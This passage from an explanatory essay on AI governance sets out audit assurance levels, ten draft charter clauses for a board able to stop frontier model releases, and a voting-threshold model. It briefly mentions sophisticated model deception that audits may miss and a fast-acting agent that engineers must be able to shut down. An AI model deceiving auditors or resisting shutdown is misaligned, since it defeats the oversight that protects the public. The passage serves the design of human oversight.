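| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the internals of key models, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in anything outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
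| 3, high | Years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant communications, with continuous monitoring of computing use | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

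Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They describe the costs as loose estimates. Many of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits.

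By these definitions, METR's team at Anthropic probably falls between the second and third levels, because the third requires full access and Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models.

The levels also help a board avoid reading too much into a good result. An auditor may be right that a company's main product is safe but know nothing about a less restricted version that the company has given to a partner. Or the company may connect the audited model to new tools a week later. A board should ask which version the auditor tested, with which settings, and whether customers will get the same one. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. A board could likewise treat a missing test as a reason to vote against release.

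More access strengthens a board's claim to better judgment and makes it easier for others to check its work. Even the fourth level of access wouldn't establish how much risk is acceptable, so the board's charter has to refer to criteria that someone else has set.

### Ten clauses for a charter

There is little research on what a review board's charter should contain. In medicine, charters set out how data monitoring committees work, but *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* found no earlier literature on what those charters contained, and its sample was small and not random. The draft below is for a seven-member board to which a company has delegated the authority to stop releases. The time limits are only suggestions.

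| Clause | Draft wording | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The board decides whether the company may release a frontier model, using the published risk criteria. It has no say over prices or research topics. | The board drifts into other disputes, or the company claims that it approved more than it did |
| Triggers | The company must submit every model above a published capability threshold, and every major change to an approved model's tools, safeguards or users. | The company calls a launch a "preview" or a risky change "maintenance" |
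| Information rights | The board and its auditors may see any evidence that bears on the criteria and talk to any employee in private. The company must list what it withholds and why. Nobody may punish an employee for answering. | Executives show the board only favourable results |
| Deadlines | The board has 21 days from receiving a complete file and may take 14 more once. The release waits. If the board still hasn't voted, the appeal panel decides within seven days. | The company rushes the board, or the board blocks a model by doing nothing |
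| Comply or explain | If the board allows a release but recommends a change, the company must make the change or publish its reasons before the release. | The company ignores advice without anyone noticing |
| Override | The company's directors may forbid a release that the board has allowed. Only the appeal panel may lift a stop. | Executives overrule the board once delay becomes expensive |
| Appeal | The company may appeal against a stop, and affected outsiders against an approval, to three people who took no part in the decision. They give written reasons within ten days. A stop stays in force meanwhile. | Nobody can correct the board's mistakes |
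| Removal | Members serve one four-year term, and the terms are staggered. Five of the other six may remove a member for misconduct or incapacity, but never for a vote. | The company dismisses members who annoy it |
| Funding | The company pays three years' budget in advance into a trust that it can't draw on. | The company starves the board after an unwelcome decision |
| Expiry | An approval lapses after a year, and the board may suspend it after unexpected serious harm. The mandate lasts five years, whatever the company reorganises, and ends only after a public review. | Old approvals cover new risks, or the board disappears in a restructuring |

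Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, explains why the triggers have to cover changes as well as launches. A company may approve a tool to support people's decisions, and the staff may gradually stop questioning what it recommends. The tool then makes the decisions in practice, under an approval that covered only support. But companies adjust their models constantly, and a board that had to approve every adjustment would have no time for the important ones. The charter therefore needs examples of what counts as a major change.

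The override clause copies an American rule on medical research. Under eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*, a university's officials may reject a study that a review board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. This suits a board that gets its authority from the company, because the board can restrict the company but can't force it to release anything. The expiry clause borrows from another US requirement, described by HHS, that research review boards have the authority to suspend a study after unexpected serious harm.

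Schuett and colleagues mention a weaker option, in which a company's directors can override the board if they reach the same voting majority. If four of seven members had voted to stop a release, 57% of the directors could let it go ahead. If most directors favoured a launch, they could override almost any stop. This option would still be useful if the company had to publish every override with a name and a reason, but a stop would then be little stronger than a comply-or-explain rule. Under the stricter clause, though, a mistaken stop stands until the appeal panel lifts it.

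Letting outsiders appeal gives people at risk a way to challenge an approval they had no part in. Competitors might use appeals to delay each other's releases, so an appeal against an approval shouldn't hold up the release unless the panel orders a delay.

None of these deadlines is short enough for an emergency. The charter could let any two members order a 72-hour stop that only the full board can extend. Even that is too slow for an agent that can do damage in minutes, so the company has to authorise its engineers in advance to shut the agent down and inform the board afterwards.

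### One release and seven votes

Suppose a company builds a model that is much better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software. The model crosses the published threshold for cyber risk, so the company has to submit it to the board. Auditors working at the second assurance level report that the model's safeguards blocked 98% of their requests for help with attacks. Three members of the board think the remaining 2% is too dangerous, and four would allow the release. Whether the release goes ahead depends on how many votes the charter requires to stop it.

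Suppose also that each member objects to a dangerous release with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.2, and that they judge independently, as Condorcet's theorem assumes. The chance that at least *k* of the seven object to a dangerous release is then

P(at least *k* objections) = Σ C(7, *j*) × 0.7^*j* × 0.3^(7−*j*), for *j* from *k* to 7,

where C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from seven. For a safe release, 0.2 and 0.8 replace 0.7 and 0.3. The last two columns of the table drop the assumption of independence. They show what happens if, in 30% of cases, all seven rely on the same briefing and vote the same way.

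| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases blocked | Dangerous stopped, with shared errors | Safe blocked, with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 89% | 16% |
| 4 | 87% | 3% | 82% | 8% |
| 5 | 65% | 0.5% | 66% | 6% |

If three objections are enough to block a release, the board stops the hypothetical model, and the company can improve the safeguards and submit it again. If four are required, the company releases the model and the board publishes the three dissents.

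The right threshold depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 10 of every 100 submitted models are dangerous, lowering the threshold from four votes to three stops about one more dangerous release and blocks about ten more safe ones. The lower threshold is worth adopting if a dangerous release is more than about ten times as bad as a wrongly blocked one. If only one in 100 is dangerous, a dangerous release would have to be more than 100 times as bad.

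Experts can help estimate these numbers, but they have no special ability to judge how many product delays are worth accepting to prevent one attack on a hospital. The company is also a poor choice to set the threshold, because it bears most of the losses from wrongful stops while strangers suffer from many of the dangerous releases. Board members have the opposite incentive if the public blames them for every disaster and hardly notices a delay. The threshold should therefore come from a legislature, or from a regulator that answers to one.

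Where no law sets a threshold, the company can choose a low one, because a stop restricts only the company. It should set it before it knows which model is coming next, publish the number, and give up the ability to change it during a review.

Changing the voting threshold has less effect when members share errors. Lowering it from four votes to three adds only seven percentage points to the share of dangerous releases stopped, compared with ten when members judge independently. Raising it can't bring the share of safe releases blocked below 6%, because when all seven members make the same mistake, they meet any threshold. For the same reason, a board that requires five votes stops slightly more dangerous releases when its members share errors.

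A misleading briefing does more damage. If the company leaves out its worst results, and members who rely on the briefing therefore object to only 30% of dangerous releases, the three-vote board stops 77% of dangerous releases. Letting any one member stop a release would raise this only to 79%, and would block 61% of safe releases. Giving some members a separate auditor would work better.

Absences matter as much as the threshold. If two members have conflicts of interest and the charter requires four votes to stop a release, the other five will stop only 53% of dangerous ones. Requiring four votes to *allow* a release would raise that to 97%, but the five would also block 26% of safe releases. The two rules give identical results when all seven members are present, so a board could easily choose one without noticing the difference. Naming substitutes in advance avoids most of the problem.

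These calculations also assume that the rule doesn't affect how people vote. In practice, a member who knows that three objections are enough may hesitate to cast the third.

### Compliance without influence

A company could adopt all ten clauses and release the same models as before. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organisations create offices and procedures because society expects them to, whether or not this improves the work. The right structure brings an organisation support and protects it from accusations of negligence. If the structure gets in the way of the work, the organisation tends to separate the two, and people then rely on confidence and good faith instead of inspecting the work.

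This could happen without anyone at an AI company lying. Executives could send the board long reports and the board could ask sensible questions, while engineers kept working toward a launch date that everyone regarded as settled. Meyer and Rowan's theory is about organisations in general, so it doesn't show how common the problem is among AI companies. Sahoo and colleagues describe a similar problem in research ethics, where people treat a record of having considered a risk as a substitute for changing the decision.

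Sahoo and colleagues think a veto would solve this. They want it to apply only above thresholds the institution sets in advance, with a right of appeal and protection from retaliation. They support the idea with a simple model in which responsibility shrinks as it passes along a chain of people. With six people and their default settings, the enforceable share is 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13%, and a veto raises it to 100%. But the 100% is an assumption of the model, so it isn't evidence that a veto works. OpenAI's board had a stronger power than a veto in 2023, when it fired the company's CEO, but he was reinstated within a week.

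The best evidence of a board's influence is a record of decisions that changed after someone challenged them. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of changed decisions is a better measure of control than the number of stops, since a board with no stops may be timid or may work with careful executives. They also want companies either to test their stop procedures under independent observation or to admit that they haven't. A board could run such a test once a year by ordering engineers, without warning, to withdraw a minor model and timing how long they take.

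A board can also lose its influence through capture, when its members come to see things as the company does. This can happen without bribery, because the people who understand frontier models best have often worked for an AI company or hope to. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. They accept that strict rules would shrink an already small pool of experts, so they suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it, which gives up a little independence for better judgment.

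Even an independent board may be reluctant to use its strongest power. Switzerland's financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its most drastic powers. A charter can make such reluctance visible by requiring the board to record its reasons for allowing a release as carefully as its reasons for stopping one.

Someone then has to review the board. Schuett and colleagues suggest a central organisation to oversee the boards of several companies. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" like the body that supervises the accounting firms of listed American companies. It would set standards with government approval, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that every checker needs another checker. They propose an independent body that would publish its own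 mistakes and dissolve after two years if no company or investor had taken part.

The chain of reviewers is less of a problem than it seems, because each reviewer can have a smaller job than the one before. The second reviewer can check whether the board saw the evidence, declared its conflicts of interest, applied the criteria and gave its real reasons, without deciding again whether the model is safe. A regulator could do this for every case that ended in a serious incident and for one in ten of the others, chosen at random after the board had closed them, so that the board couldn't save its best work for the cases it expected to be reviewed.
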